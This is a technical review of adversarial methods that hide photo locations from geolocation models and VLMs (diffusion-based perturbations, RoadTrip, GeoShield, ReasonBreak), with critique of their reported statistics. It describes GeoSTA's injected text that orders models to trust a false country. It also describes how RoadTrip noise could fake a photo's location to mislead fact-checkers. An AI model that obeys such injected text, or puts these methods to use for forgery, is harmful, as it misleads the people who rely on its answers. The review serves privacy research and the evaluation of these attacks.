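*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which uses inversion to mislead image classifiers. The method inverts a photo part of the way to noise, changes the latent so that a surrogate classifier errs, and uses the diffusion model to finish the picture. Inverting almost to pure noise can distort the picture badly, but stopping close to the photo leaves the attack little room to change anything. Other researchers have since applied the approach to face recognition, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

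The Fudan group's version for geolocation works like this:

1. Choose a false location $G'$. The group takes the true one from the photo's GPS data or, if there is none, from a geolocation model's guess, and picks a place far from it.
2. Invert the photo to step 30 of 50.
3. Remove one step of noise, decode the latent into a picture and compute a loss on that picture.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent, blend it with the gradients from earlier steps and shift the latent a little against the result.
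5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the noise is gone. Then compute the loss on the finished picture and use its gradient to adjust the starting latent from step 2.
6. Go through steps 3 to 5 fifteen times, each time from the adjusted latent.

If 30 steps of noise remain at the start, as the printed algorithm implies, each photo takes 450 denoising steps. Under Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, about 16% of the latent's variance at that starting point comes directly from the photo, and the rest is noise.

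The loss has three terms. With $v(x)$ for GeoCLIP's embedding of a picture and $\ell(G')$ for its embedding of the false location, it is

$$1-\frac{\cos\big(v(x_t),\ell(G')\big)}{\tau}+\gamma_{\text{TV}}L_{\text{TV}}(x_t)+\gamma_{\text{edge}}L_{\text{edge}}(x_t,x_{t+1}).$$

The first term falls as the picture comes to resemble photos from the false location. Dividing the cosine by $\tau=0.07$ multiplies it by about 14, which gives it more weight relative to the other two terms. Step 4 blends the gradients, giving the newest a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The step size is 1.0 within a pass and 0.5 for adjusting the starting latent.

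$L_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation, is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Minimising it suppresses speckle but also favours blur, because a jump of 0.8 between two pixels adds 0.64 to the sum, while the same change spread over four jumps of 0.2 adds only 0.16. It therefore tends to blur small lettering, whose strokes consist of such sharp jumps.

$L_{\text{edge}}$ counters the blur. It applies the Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes in each direction, to the current picture and the one from the previous denoising step, and penalises any difference between the results. Because it never compares the picture with the original photo, small changes can add up over many steps. DiffAttack keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted latent as a fixed reference and penalises the altered latent for departing from the copy's structure.

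The published settings do not include the weights $\gamma_{\text{TV}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{edge}}$, so it is hard to judge how strongly these terms constrain the image. The Fudan group acknowledge that the method loses fine details such as small text and attribute this to the diffusion model.

### What GeoCLIP learned

Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah (2023), in *GeoCLIP*, replaced CLIP's captions with coordinates. They trained the model on 4.72 million geotagged Flickr photos so that each photo's embedding is close to that of its location. To locate a new photo, they compare its embedding with those of 100,000 or more coordinates and take the best match.

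Latitude and longitude are only two numbers, and a plain neural network finds it hard to tell apart places whose numbers nearly coincide. The location encoder first projects the coordinates onto a map that keeps areas in proportion. It then multiplies them by a matrix $R$ of random numbers and takes sines and cosines,

$$\gamma(G)=\big[\cos(2\pi RG),\ \sin(2\pi RG)\big].$$

Small numbers in $R$ give waves that change slowly across the globe, and large ones give waves that change within a short distance. GeoCLIP uses three sizes and adds the results. It placed 1.07% of Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km with the slow waves alone, 13.61% with the fast waves alone, and 14.11% with all three sizes.

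A false target given as coordinates also brings in no parked cars or weather, as a street photo from the same place would.

The Fudan group expect GeoCLIP to transfer better than ordinary CLIP, which they think emphasises the match between picture and text over geographic clues. But GeoCLIP's image encoder is itself a frozen CLIP model, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, on top of which Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues trained only two small layers. Those layers cannot recover any clue that the frozen model loses.

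Treat the two layers as one matrix $W$ and write $f(x)$ for CLIP's own embedding. Leaving aside the division by length and any non-linearity between the layers,

$$v(x)\cdot\ell(G')=\big(Wf(x)\big)\cdot\ell(G')=f(x)\cdot\big(W^{\mathsf T}\ell(G')\big).$$

Pushing the photo towards Helsinki in GeoCLIP therefore means pushing its CLIP embedding in the direction that the training photos associate with Helsinki. That direction is probably a better guide to geography than what GeoShield gets by subtracting a description. But this is still a targeted attack on CLIP, and it uses only one encoder, whereas GeoShield and M-Attack use three.

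### The case against pixel noise

*Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that pixel noise falls short because a pixel budget forces a choice between noise that people can see and noise that is too weak, and because the CLIP surrogates are poor at geography. On the first point, Chen and colleagues add that pixel attacks tend to produce fine-grained noise that overfits the surrogate, while changes to the latent produce larger shapes with some meaning, because the denoising removes the fine noise. They tested this on image classifiers, which do not write out reasoning or read signs.

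The Fudan group's ablations cannot confirm either reason, because they vary only the false target and how much the attacked model reasons. None replaces GeoCLIP with CLIP or applies GeoCLIP's gradient to the pixels. The comparison with GeoShield and M-Attack changes the surrogate, where the perturbation is applied and the limit on its size together, so any of the three could explain the new method's better results, such as those at street level on all five commercial models with the DoxBench photos.

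Another team has come close to one of the missing experiments. Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari (2026), in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, push a photo towards a false location with ordinary pixel noise. They attack retrieval models, the family to which GeoCLIP belongs. A direct push can get stuck, because similar buildings or plants occur in places far apart, so their method tries detours. In each round it:

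- draws several random stops inside a circle around the false location,
- runs PGD towards each stop, starting from the best perturbations so far,
- keeps the few whose predicted location comes closest to the false one.

The circle shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. Niccoli and colleagues report that the noise also works on two geolocation models they did not use to compute it, and that it beats GeoShield, most clearly at very small budgets. If so, a tight pixel budget is less of an obstacle than the Fudan group suggest, at least against specialised geolocation models, though commercial VLMs may respond differently.

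The loss of small text could more simply explain part of the Fudan results. GeoCLIP is much better at identifying countries than streets. When Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues tested it on a worldwide set of street scenes, it placed 45.7% of photos within 750 km but only 0.6% within 1 km. A perturbation that worked by exploiting what GeoCLIP has learned should therefore do best at country level. But the new method beats its rivals most consistently at street level, and on two of the five models GeoShield is better at hiding which country Street View photos were taken in. Blurred signs and house numbers would produce this pattern.

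Running unprotected photos through the same inversion and denoising, with no shift towards a false location, would test this. The paper's closest experiment is a purification test that used another diffusion method, DiffPure, to add noise to photos, including unprotected ones, and remove it again. For the unprotected photos, the share that GPT-5 placed within 1 km fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and within 25 km from 56.7% to 30.0%. Claude Opus 4.5's share within 1 km fell only from 23.3% to 20.0%. These percentages fit a set of 30 photos, in which case GPT-5 went from placing six within 1 km to placing two. For GPT-5 at least, passing a photo through a diffusion model may by itself hide much of its location information.

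### Canberra, Beijing or New Delhi

The group tested the coordinates of the capitals of Australia, China and India as false targets on a subset of DoxBench. GPT-5's average error rose from about 20 km to between 113 and 206 km.

| Model | False target | Average error (km) | Median error (km) | Within 25 km (%) | Within 750 km (%) | Usable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none (unprotected) | 20.3 | 5.3 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
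| GPT-5 | Australia | 198.4 | 78.9 | 20.7 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 | China | 206.0 | 32.5 | 16.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5 | India | 113.0 | 32.9 | 23.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none (unprotected) | 16.9 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Australia | 135.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | China | 117.0 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | India | 129.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

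The last two columns are identical in every row, so every usable answer lay within 750 km of the true spot. The DoxBench photos come from California, more than 9,000 km from any of the three capitals, and no answer landed in Australia, China or India. The perturbation moves the image toward the false target only in GeoCLIP's embedding space. Its effect on GPT-5 and Claude is a general disturbance, enough to make them get the neighbourhood wrong and often the city. The group call the protection "target-agnostic", which is fair, but it also means that choosing the false place carefully adds little that these tests can detect.

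The differences between the three targets are probably noise. The group describe the subset as the 150 most fragile images, but two of the shares in the tests with China, 91.7% and 58.3%, are impossible with 150 photos. Both are multiples of one-twelfth, while the shares for India are multiples of one-thirtieth, so the targets may not have had the same number of photos.

Because the result depends only weakly on the target, the method can also be used on photos without GPS data. When the group had GeoCLIP estimate the true location first, the average error after protection changed by only 4.8%. This was an easy test, since GeoCLIP placed 98.5% of these Californian photos within 750 km of their true locations. It would often get the country wrong on photos from elsewhere, but that matters little unless the false target happens to lie near the true location.

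The other ablation varied how much the attacked model reasons. At low, medium and high effort, GPT-5's average error on protected photos was 176, 137 and 163 km, compared with 19 to 28 km on unprotected ones. At each setting it placed 6.7% of the protected photos within 1 km. As the group raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning budget from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, its average error fell from 169 to 123 km, then rose to 249 km. Neither model recovered the location with extra reasoning, which agrees with what Nie and colleagues found for captions.

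### Where the 2,500 km come from

The introduction of *Hiding in Plain Sight* states that the method drives predictions more than 2,500 km from the ground truth. In the main tables, only one figure for the perturbation is that high: 2,657 km for Qwen3-VL Plus on Street View photos. That figure is a "deviation", the average distance between a model's guesses before and after the protection, not the distance from the ground truth.

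Deviation can be large even when the error hardly changes. Suppose a photo shows Berlin and the model first guesses Warsaw, about 520 km away. After protection it guesses Amsterdam, about 580 km away on the other side. The error has grown by only 60 km, but the deviation, the distance between the two guesses, is about 1,100 km. Qwen3-VL Plus placed only 54.6% of the unprotected photos within 750 km of their true locations, so many of its first guesses were already wrong. M-Attack's deviation on the same model and photos was 2,436 km.

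The average distance from the truth was 1,880 km for Qwen3-VL Plus and between 428 and 717 km for the other four models. These averages must leave out some large errors, as the one for GPT-4.1 with GeoShield did. The distance between two guesses can never exceed the sum of their distances from the true spot, and Qwen3-VL Plus answered for every photo both times. Its average errors before and after were 655 and 1,880 km, so its average deviation should be at most 2,535 km, but the reported deviation is larger.

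The untrimmed average for Qwen3-VL Plus could therefore be above 2,500 km, but a few guesses on the wrong continent would be enough to cause that. The median error was 721 km, and 65.7% of the guesses on protected photos were still within 2,500 km of the true location, down from 81.8%. On the DoxBench photos, which are closer to what people post, the deviation never exceeded 550 km. In the group's tables, average errors exceed 2,500 km only for the optional extension, which visibly repaints parts of the photo.

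## How a landmark comes to be mistaken for another place

Most photos of homes and streets contain only weak clues to their location, so a model has to combine several of them. A famous landmark can be enough on its own. The Eiffel Tower probably appears in thousands of a VLM's training pictures, taken from every side and with captions that name it, so the model can answer "Paris" without the help of a kerb or shop sign.

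A model that locates a street photo by what most of its clues suggest may still find the place when adversarial noise corrupts two of five. In a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the noise needs to corrupt only one clue, the tower itself. But a model that has memorised the tower can recognise it even in a bad picture, so corrupting that clue takes stronger noise.

### From the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo Tower

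Tokyo Tower is a steel lattice tower shaped much like the Eiffel Tower, so a model might plausibly mistake one for the other. A simplified encoder could have embeddings with only three numbers, one each for "lattice tower", "Paris" and "Tokyo". The values below are invented, and real encoders are not this simple.

In this encoder, "Eiffel Tower" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), "Tokyo Tower" has (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "a tower" has (1, 0, 0). The table gives the cosine similarity of a photo of the Eiffel Tower to each phrase, before and after three perturbations.

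| Photo | Embedding | "Eiffel Tower" | "Tokyo Tower" | "a tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (0.80, 0.55, 0.24) | **0.97** | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Small push towards Tokyo | (0.80, 0.45, 0.40) | **0.91** | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Larger push towards Tokyo | (0.80, 0.24, 0.55) | 0.78 | **0.97** | 0.80 |
| Push away from the original | (0.96, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.89 | 0.89 | **0.96** |

The small push moves the embedding, but "Eiffel Tower" is still the nearest phrase. The larger push makes "Tokyo Tower" the nearest phrase, even though the new embedding has a similarity of 0.90 to the original. This swap takes only a small change because the two towers share the "lattice tower" part, which the perturbation can leave unchanged. To make the model mistake the photo for the Great Pyramid, the perturbation would have to remove that part as well.

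A VLM generates its answer from the embeddings of the whole photo rather than by looking up the nearest phrase. In a wide shot of the Eiffel Tower, the bridges over the Seine and the French road signs would therefore still point to Paris, but a close-up lacks those clues.

### Another place, no place or a vaguer place

The model's answer about the perturbed photograph of the tower can go wrong in different ways. It may name Tokyo, about 9,700 km away, or describe a metal tower without naming a place. It may also still answer "Paris" but give the coordinates of the city centre, about 4 km from the tower.

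Under the usual scores, the Paris answer is a miss at 1 km and a hit at 25 km, while the other two are misses at every distance. When only the country is scored, the Paris answer counts as correct, and the Tokyo answer gets the same score as no answer, so the two can't be told apart unless the researchers also record what the model said.

On everyday photos, perturbations often make answers vaguer. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, GPT-5 placed 19.1% of DoxBench's photos of people in private spaces within 1 km of the true location. The diffusion-based perturbation cut that share to 2.3%, but the share placed within 750 km stayed above 90%. Luo and colleagues saw the same effect on a landmark, though they used a visible overlay. When they covered the cross on a church in Suzhou, o3 could name only the city. In Li and colleagues' captioning tests, GPT-4o also gave generic answers, calling some perturbed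 pictures "blurry" or "abstract".

### The documented confusions

The named cases of a model placing a landmark in the wrong country come from *Beyond Pixels* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, GeoSTA, adds a line or two of false text in a margin beside the photo without changing the photo's pixels, so it uses no gradients.

| Landmark | Model | True country | Model's answer | Text that misled the model |
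|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlion statue | probably o3 | Singapore | Malaysia | an order to trust the false location, and a claim that the statue is a similar one in Johor Bahru |
| First Church of Otago | o3 | New Zealand | Australia | a bare claim that the photo was taken in Australia |
| Grand Palace | o3 | Thailand | Cambodia | an order to trust the false location |
| Big Ben | GPT-4o | England | United States | an order to trust the false location, and a claim that the tower is a replica |
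| Colosseum | o3 | Italy | France | the complete GeoSTA text |

The Merlion entry includes the word "probably" because Zhu and colleagues name o3 only as the model that placed the unaltered photo in Singapore. They chose all five cases to illustrate their method, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often.

The false country has to be plausible. A caption naming Australia misled o3 about the Gothic church in New Zealand, but a caption naming Egypt, where historic buildings look very different, did not. GeoSTA therefore uses a helper model to rank the countries where the photo might have been taken, and picks the most likely wrong one. For the Merlion, the ranking was Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines.

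If the first text fails, GeoSTA prompts the target model for a reason the photo could not come from the false country, then has the helper write new text that explains the reason away. The target model's output for the Merlion photo was that the water-spouting statue is a national icon of Singapore, and the helper responded with the claim about Johor Bahru. In the Big Ben case, GPT-4o's output noted the conflict between the text and the picture until the text described the tower as a replica.

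These errors differ from the tower swap in the invented example because the text changes what the model infers from the landmark, whereas noise would have to change how the encoder represents it. GPT-4o can recognise the shape of Big Ben and still answer "United States", because famous buildings have copies elsewhere.

The most effective part of the text also differed between the two models. On photos of famous landmarks, an order to trust the false location misled o3 in 74% of cases, while a plausible excuse without the order misled it in only 14%. The excuse misled GPT-4o more often than the order did, in 86% of cases compared with 70%.

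There is no comparable list for invisible perturbations. The before-and-after answers that Liu and colleagues discuss for GeoShield and M-Attack concern ordinary street scenes, the one in Setagaya that the model likened to Singapore and the one in Recife that it placed in Beirut. *Hiding in Plain Sight* prints example answers from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the places anonymised, and its test photos are everyday pictures and street views. Shi and colleagues removed famous sights from their test set, and Wu and colleagues left out photos dominated by one. Invisible noise could plausibly make a model mistake one named landmark for another, but these studies do not document a case.

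### How often noise moves a landmark to another country

None of these papers reports how often a model mistakes one landmark for another. The closest figures are from Zhu and colleagues, who measured how often models named the wrong country under GeoSTA and two noise attacks. They asked five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-VL-Max and Claude Opus 4) which country each photo was taken in. One set has representative landmarks from 50 countries, and the other two have 100 photos each, drawn at random from a Google collection of landmark photos and from Google Street View. The table averages the percentage of wrong countries over the five models.

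| Change to the photo | Famous landmarks | Google's landmark photos | Street View |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| SSA-CWA noise | 12.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| M-Attack noise | 30.0 | 80.8 | 83.0 |
| GeoSTA text | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

M-Attack made models name the wrong country for most street scenes but for fewer than a third of the famous landmarks, even though Zhu and colleagues judged that the noise visibly degraded the pictures. This attack evidently has difficulty making models misplace a landmark they have memorised. Results for Google's landmark photos were closer to those for street scenes, probably because a random sample contains many minor monuments that the models have not memorised.

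The gap between famous landmarks and other places is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o supplied the correct answer for photos without a recorded location. GPT-4o made no errors on the unaltered Street View photos, yet Liu and colleagues found that it placed only 73.4% of their Street View photos within 750 km of the true location. So its own guesses probably served as the answer key, and another model could be marked wrong for a correct answer where GPT-4o was mistaken. This matters less for the famous landmarks, whose countries are easy to establish.

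M-Attack's 30% is also only an upper limit on how often models mistook a photo for another place, because an answer that named no country could count as a success. Zhu and colleagues report that GeoSTA's wrong answers nearly always matched the country in the text, but they give no such figure for the noise attacks. M-Attack's rate ranged from 18% on Claude Opus 4 to 42% on Qwen-VL-Max, which had already misplaced 16% of the unaltered photos. The set had about 50 photos, so each one changes a rate by about 2 percentage points.

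### Attacks on recognition networks before VLMs

Before VLMs could locate photos, researchers were already trying to hide places from recognition software. The Pixel Privacy task began in 2018 at MediaEval, a series of shared challenges for multimedia research. It asked teams to alter photos so that a classifier could no longer recognise the type of scene but people still found the photos attractive.

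In 2022 Trung-Nghia Le and colleagues studied landmark recognition in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection*. They ran PGD on several networks at once, so that the noise would transfer to a network they had not used, and added the noise only to selected regions. One version chose the regions that mattered most to the networks, and another chose those that people are least likely to look at. They tested the method on Places365, a collection sorted by type of scene, so the errors they measured were between types, such as a church taken for a castle, rather than between individual landmarks.

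A classifier of this kind has to pick one label from a fixed list, so it cannot output that a picture is too blurry to place. Any successful attack therefore produces a specific wrong label. A vision-language model can also give a vague answer, so the success rates of the older attacks do not carry over to it.

### RoadTrip: choosing the false place

Retrieval models such as GeoCLIP also always give a specific location, because they return the best match from a gallery of coordinates. Niccoli and colleagues exploit this in RoadTrip, a July 2026 attack that moves a photo's predicted location toward a false one through random intermediate locations. They present it only as a way to protect privacy, but whoever adds the noise chooses the false location, so the same method could be used to fake where a photo was taken.

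The loss compares the whole gallery at once. With $v$ for the photo's embedding, $g_i$ for the embedding of gallery entry $i$ and $T$ for the false location, the scores are $s_i=v\cdot g_i$ and the loss is

$$L=-\log p_T,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)} .$$

Its gradient with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_v L=\sum_i p_i\,g_i-g_T .$$

A step against this gradient moves the embedding towards the false location and away from whichever entries currently score highest. If the model assigns almost all the probability to Paris, the step points from Paris to Tokyo, like the push in the invented example. The diffusion method's loss only pulls the embedding towards the false location.

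With full access to GeoCLIP and a perturbation budget of 2/255, RoadTrip made the model place 93.4% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km of a false location more than 2,500 km from the true one. Ordinary PGD reached 71.8%. At 4/255 the two were close, at 98.9% for RoadTrip and 96.6% for PGD. On YFCC4k, a set of about 4,000 more varied photos, RoadTrip reached 88.6% and PGD 62.3% at 2/255.

The improvement seems to come from the random stops, since running five PGD searches and keeping the best result reached only 72.1%. Five fixed stops between the true and the false place did much worse than no stops, at 32.1%. The percentages for these two variants are consistent with samples of 111 and 1,111 photos, and the main results with nearly 3,000, so the comparison is rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more. RoadTrip is also fast, taking roughly 2.5 seconds per photo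 on one graphics card.

Niccoli and colleagues also tried the noise on Img2Loc and G3, two systems they had not used to compute it. Img2Loc retrieves similar photos and puts their coordinates into a vision-language model's prompt as evidence. Noise that misdirects the search can give the model false coordinates, much as GeoSTA gives it false text. Under their noise at 2/255, Img2Loc placed 16.1% of the RoadTrip photos within 750 km of their true location, compared with 47.5% under GeoShield's noise. The figures for G3 were 8.1% and 62.5%.

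These transfer results are limited evidence for two reasons. GeoCLIP, Img2Loc and G3 all build on CLIP image encoders, so transfer among them is easier than transfer to GPT-5. Niccoli and colleagues also measured only how often the two systems missed the true place, not whether the answers were near the false one.

### Misleading people who verify photos

Journalists and investigators often have to check whether a photo comes from the place its caption names. If someone posts a picture of a burnt-out building in one city and claims it was taken in another, RoadTrip noise could make GeoCLIP place the photo in the claimed city. A street-level match from GeoCLIP would then be poor evidence that the caption is true, because the model places only 14.1% of unaltered Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km of their true location but 93.4% of manipulated photos within 1 km of the false one.

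This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because RoadTrip takes its false locations from the gallery, while an unaltered photo may have no gallery entry within 1 km. Even so, if one photo in 100 were manipulated this way, about 6% of street-level matches would be false. A newsroom that looked only at the photos GeoCLIP matched most precisely would therefore see a higher proportion of manipulated photos than if it looked at all of them.

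Forging a location this way requires knowing which model the checker uses. When the diffusion method targeted Australia, China or India, commercial VLMs did not place a single Californian photo in the chosen country. Attacks that copy another photo's embedding might do better. Nie and colleagues' O-Attack often made commercial models describe the target picture, but they tested captions, not locations.

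Casting doubt on a true photo is easier because any wrong answer is enough, so the noise can be untargeted. Someone could add noise to an authentic picture of an event and repost it, so that an automated check contradicts the correct caption. None of these papers tested either kind of misuse on working verification tools.

Because the noise barely changes what people see, a checker can still compare the buildings in the photo with satellite or street-level images by eye. Finding the earliest copy online also helps, since only the reposted version carries the noise. GeoSTA's text is less useful to a forger, because anyone who opens the picture can read it.

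## How far accuracy falls, from street level to country level

Three groups have tested invisible perturbations on whole sets of photos, and they report the results in different measures. Liu and colleagues give the share of photos a model still locates after GeoShield perturbs them. Zhang and colleagues give the share of correct answers that ReasonBreak removes. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, from a Fudan group, gives accuracies, average errors and the distance between a model's guesses before and after the perturbation.

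The scale that Zhang and colleagues use, the privacy protection rate, fits all three. If the model sees the same photos with and without the perturbation, the number of photos cancels, and accuracies are enough to compute it:

$$\text{PPR}=1-\frac{A_{\text{protected}}}{A_{\text{clean}}} .$$

GeoShield cut GPT-4o's country-level accuracy on Street View photos from 73.4% to 17.5%, a protection rate of $1-17.5/73.4$, or 76%. It cut Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 79.2% to 59.1%, a protection rate of 25%.

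The rate adjusts for how accurate a model was before the attack, but it doesn't show how many photos the model still locates correctly. A fall in accuracy from 10% to 5% and a fall from 80% to 40% both give a rate of 50%, but the second leaves eight times as many photos correctly located. The rate is best read alongside the accuracies.

### GeoShield on photos from around the world

The table gives the percentage of photos that each model placed within each distance of the true location in Liu and colleagues' tests, before and after GeoShield perturbed the photos with a budget of 8/255.

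| Photos | Model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street View | GPT-4o | 7.3 → 1.1 | 17.7 → 2.9 | 41.6 → 7.6 | 73.4 → 17.5 | 90.6 → 33.8 |
| Street View | GPT-4.1 | 9.1 → 1.4 | 23.2 → 3.6 | 48.5 → 9.1 | 78.0 → 20.9 | 92.8 → 37.9 |
| Street View | Claude 3.5 | 4.9 → 0.1 | 9.0 → 1.1 | 27.5 → 5.2 | 57.8 → 12.5 | 78.1 → 27.4 |
| Street View | Gemini 2.5 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 21.9 → 13.0 | 47.6 → 32.4 | 79.2 → 59.1 | 93.5 → 80.9 |
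| Im2GPS3k | GPT-4o | 14.4 → 4.0 | 38.9 → 9.7 | 55.8 → 12.3 | 71.4 → 20.0 | 84.6 → 5.8 (misprint) |
| Im2GPS3k | GPT-4.1 | 18.2 → 9.2 | 46.3 → 13.2 | 59.4 → 16.2 | 73.9 → 23.2 | 87.4 → 38.3 |
| Im2GPS3k | Claude 3.5 | 9.1 → 2.4 | 30.0 → 6.7 | 43.4 → 8.6 | 61.9 → 14.6 | 77.1 → 30.1 |
| Im2GPS3k | Gemini 2.5 | 18.2 → 10.4 | 45.5 → 25.4 | 59.7 → 31.8 | 74.9 → 41.7 | 86.4 → 55.3 |

The marked cell must be wrong. Every photo placed within 750 km of its true location is also within 2,500 km, so accuracy cannot fall from 20.0% to 5.8% as the radius grows. The error appears in both the preprint by Liu and colleagues and the AAAI version. The first digit may be missing, since 35.8% would fall between the 33.8% for GPT-4o on Street View and the 38.3% for GPT-4.1 on Im2GPS3k, but this is a guess, and the cell is best ignored.

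Converted to protection rates, the street-level and country-level results look like this:

| Model | Street View, 1 km | Street View, 750 km | Im2GPS3k, 1 km | Im2GPS3k, 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 73% | 49% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 46% | 25% | 43% | 44% |

Gemini 2.5 is clearly the hardest of the four to mislead. Liu and colleagues do not explain why, but an image encoder that differs more from CLIP than the others do would produce this. GeoShield still did better on it than M-Attack, the strongest general attack they tried. M-Attack's country-level protection rates on Street View were 34%, 30%, 38% and 16%, in the order of the table.

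Many of the Im2GPS3k photos show well-known sights. At country level, GeoShield protects them about as well as Street View scenes, and better on Gemini 2.5. At street level it protects them less well, especially against GPT-4.1. That model placed 13.2% of the protected photos in the right city and 9.2% within 1 km, so about 70% of its city-level hits were also within 1 km, compared with about 40% without protection. Famous sights that remain recognisable despite the noise would produce this pattern, because recognising the Eiffel Tower, for example, locates a photo to within a few hundred metres. However, the other three models barely show the pattern, and the table has a misprint elsewhere, so the GPT-4.1 figures may also be wrong.

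Even after a large drop in accuracy, a model's guesses still contain some information about location. GPT-4o placed 33.8% of protected Street View photos within 2,500 km of the true spot, compared with about 4% for random guesses over the globe.

Chance has little influence on these numbers because the Street View set has 1,602 photos, enough to measure an accuracy of 17.5% to within about 2 percentage points. The random-noise control shows how much the protection rate varies without effective protection. At 1 km, the rate was 5.5% for GPT-4o and −5.5% for GPT-4.1, a difference of seven or eight photos in each case. Those rates are based on 117 and 146 correct answers, far more than ReasonBreak's street-level figures are.

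### ReasonBreak on photos from one state

Zhang and colleagues tested ReasonBreak on DoxBench, a collection of iPhone photos from California, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice GeoShield's. They score the model's guesses by administrative area. The table gives ReasonBreak's protection rate in per cent when only the first guess counts, and averages for the two rival attacks.

| Model | State | Metropolitan area | Census tract | Census block |
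|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9 | 10.6 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| QVQ-Max | 46.2 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| QwenVL Max | 55.3 | 55.8 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| QwenVL 2.5 72B | 46.3 | 49.2 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| InternVL 3.0 72B | 10.8 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| **Average, ReasonBreak** | 26.4 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| Average, AnyAttack | 21.1 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
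| Average, M-Attack | 17.0 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 16.4 |

At state level, the seven models misplaced an average of 26.4% of the photos they had previously placed correctly, but no single model was close to that average. Three models from Alibaba misplaced about half of these photos, and the other four misplaced between 7% and 12%. Those four include all three models from OpenAI and Google, which a stranger is most likely to use.

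Every photo comes from California, so protecting one at state level means moving the model's guess out of the state, while at tract level moving it to a neighbouring district of the same town is enough. The test has no country level, which is normally scored as a guess within 750 km of the true location. A guess in Nevada counts as a miss at state level but would usually be within that distance, so protection at country level was probably no higher than the state figures.

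The block-level rates are based on very few photos. For o3, the rates for ReasonBreak, AnyAttack and M-Attack are 25.9%, 18.5% and 14.8%, which fit 7, 5 and 4 photos out of 27. For GPT-5, the rates fit 9, 9 and 7 out of 31. If these counts are right, ReasonBreak led AnyAttack by two photos on o3 and tied with it on GPT-5.

If InternVL's 58.3% represents 7 of 12 photos, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 81%. Much of the support for the claim that ReasonBreak nearly doubles block-level protection also comes from this one result. Without InternVL, ReasonBreak's average is 29.4%, 1.5 times AnyAttack's 19.6%.

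The three attacks do not always seem to be scored against the same number of correctly located photos. With QVQ-Max, AnyAttack's 15.4% and M-Attack's 23.1% fit 2 and 3 photos out of 13, while ReasonBreak's 25.0% fits 3 out of 12 but no whole number out of 13. If these counts are right, ReasonBreak and M-Attack each removed three correct answers, and ReasonBreak scored higher because the model had located one photo fewer in the unprotected run used for comparison.

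An odd result for o3 also suggests that the first-guess and three-guess rates come from separate runs. At state level, ReasonBreak's protection rate is 11.5% for the first guess but 42.6% when any of three guesses may be right. Any photo that o3 places correctly on its first guess also counts as correct with three guesses. For both rates to come from one set of answers, o3 would have to name the right state for at least 1.5 times as many unprotected photos with three guesses as with one. That is hard to believe, because three candidate addresses for the same photo usually lie in the same state. A second run in which o3 declined to answer more often would be a simpler explanation.

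Listing negative rates as zero probably helps AnyAttack and M-Attack more than ReasonBreak, because those two account for six of the seven zeros in the table of first guesses. Readers also cannot tell an attack that had no effect from one after which the model located more photos than before.

None of the three groups' main tables has error bars. Protection rates would be more useful if they came with counts of the photos the model lost (got wrong only with the noise) and gained (got right only with the noise). InternVL's 58.3% could mean that 7 of 12 photos were lost and none gained, or that 9 were lost and 2 others gained. McNemar's exact test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split the changed photos at least this unevenly, gives a probability of 1.6% in the first case, which passes the customary 5% threshold, and 6.5% in the second, which does not.

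### The diffusion method on the same photos

The Fudan group also used DoxBench, so their results are directly relevant to ReasonBreak's. Their method has no pixel budget. *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the following accuracies, in per cent, for DoxBench photos of people in private spaces, before and after the photos were altered. An answer is usable if it contains a location that can be checked.

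| Model | Usable answers | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 → 95.8 | 19.1 → 2.3 | 59.3 → 33.2 | 89.3 → 73.8 | 90.6 → 95.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 4.3 | 50.6 → 33.3 | 86.7 → 75.5 | 89.7 → 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.2 → 89.1 | 19.4 → 2.3 | 56.8 → 35.6 | 80.0 → 77.4 | 82.7 → 88.6 |
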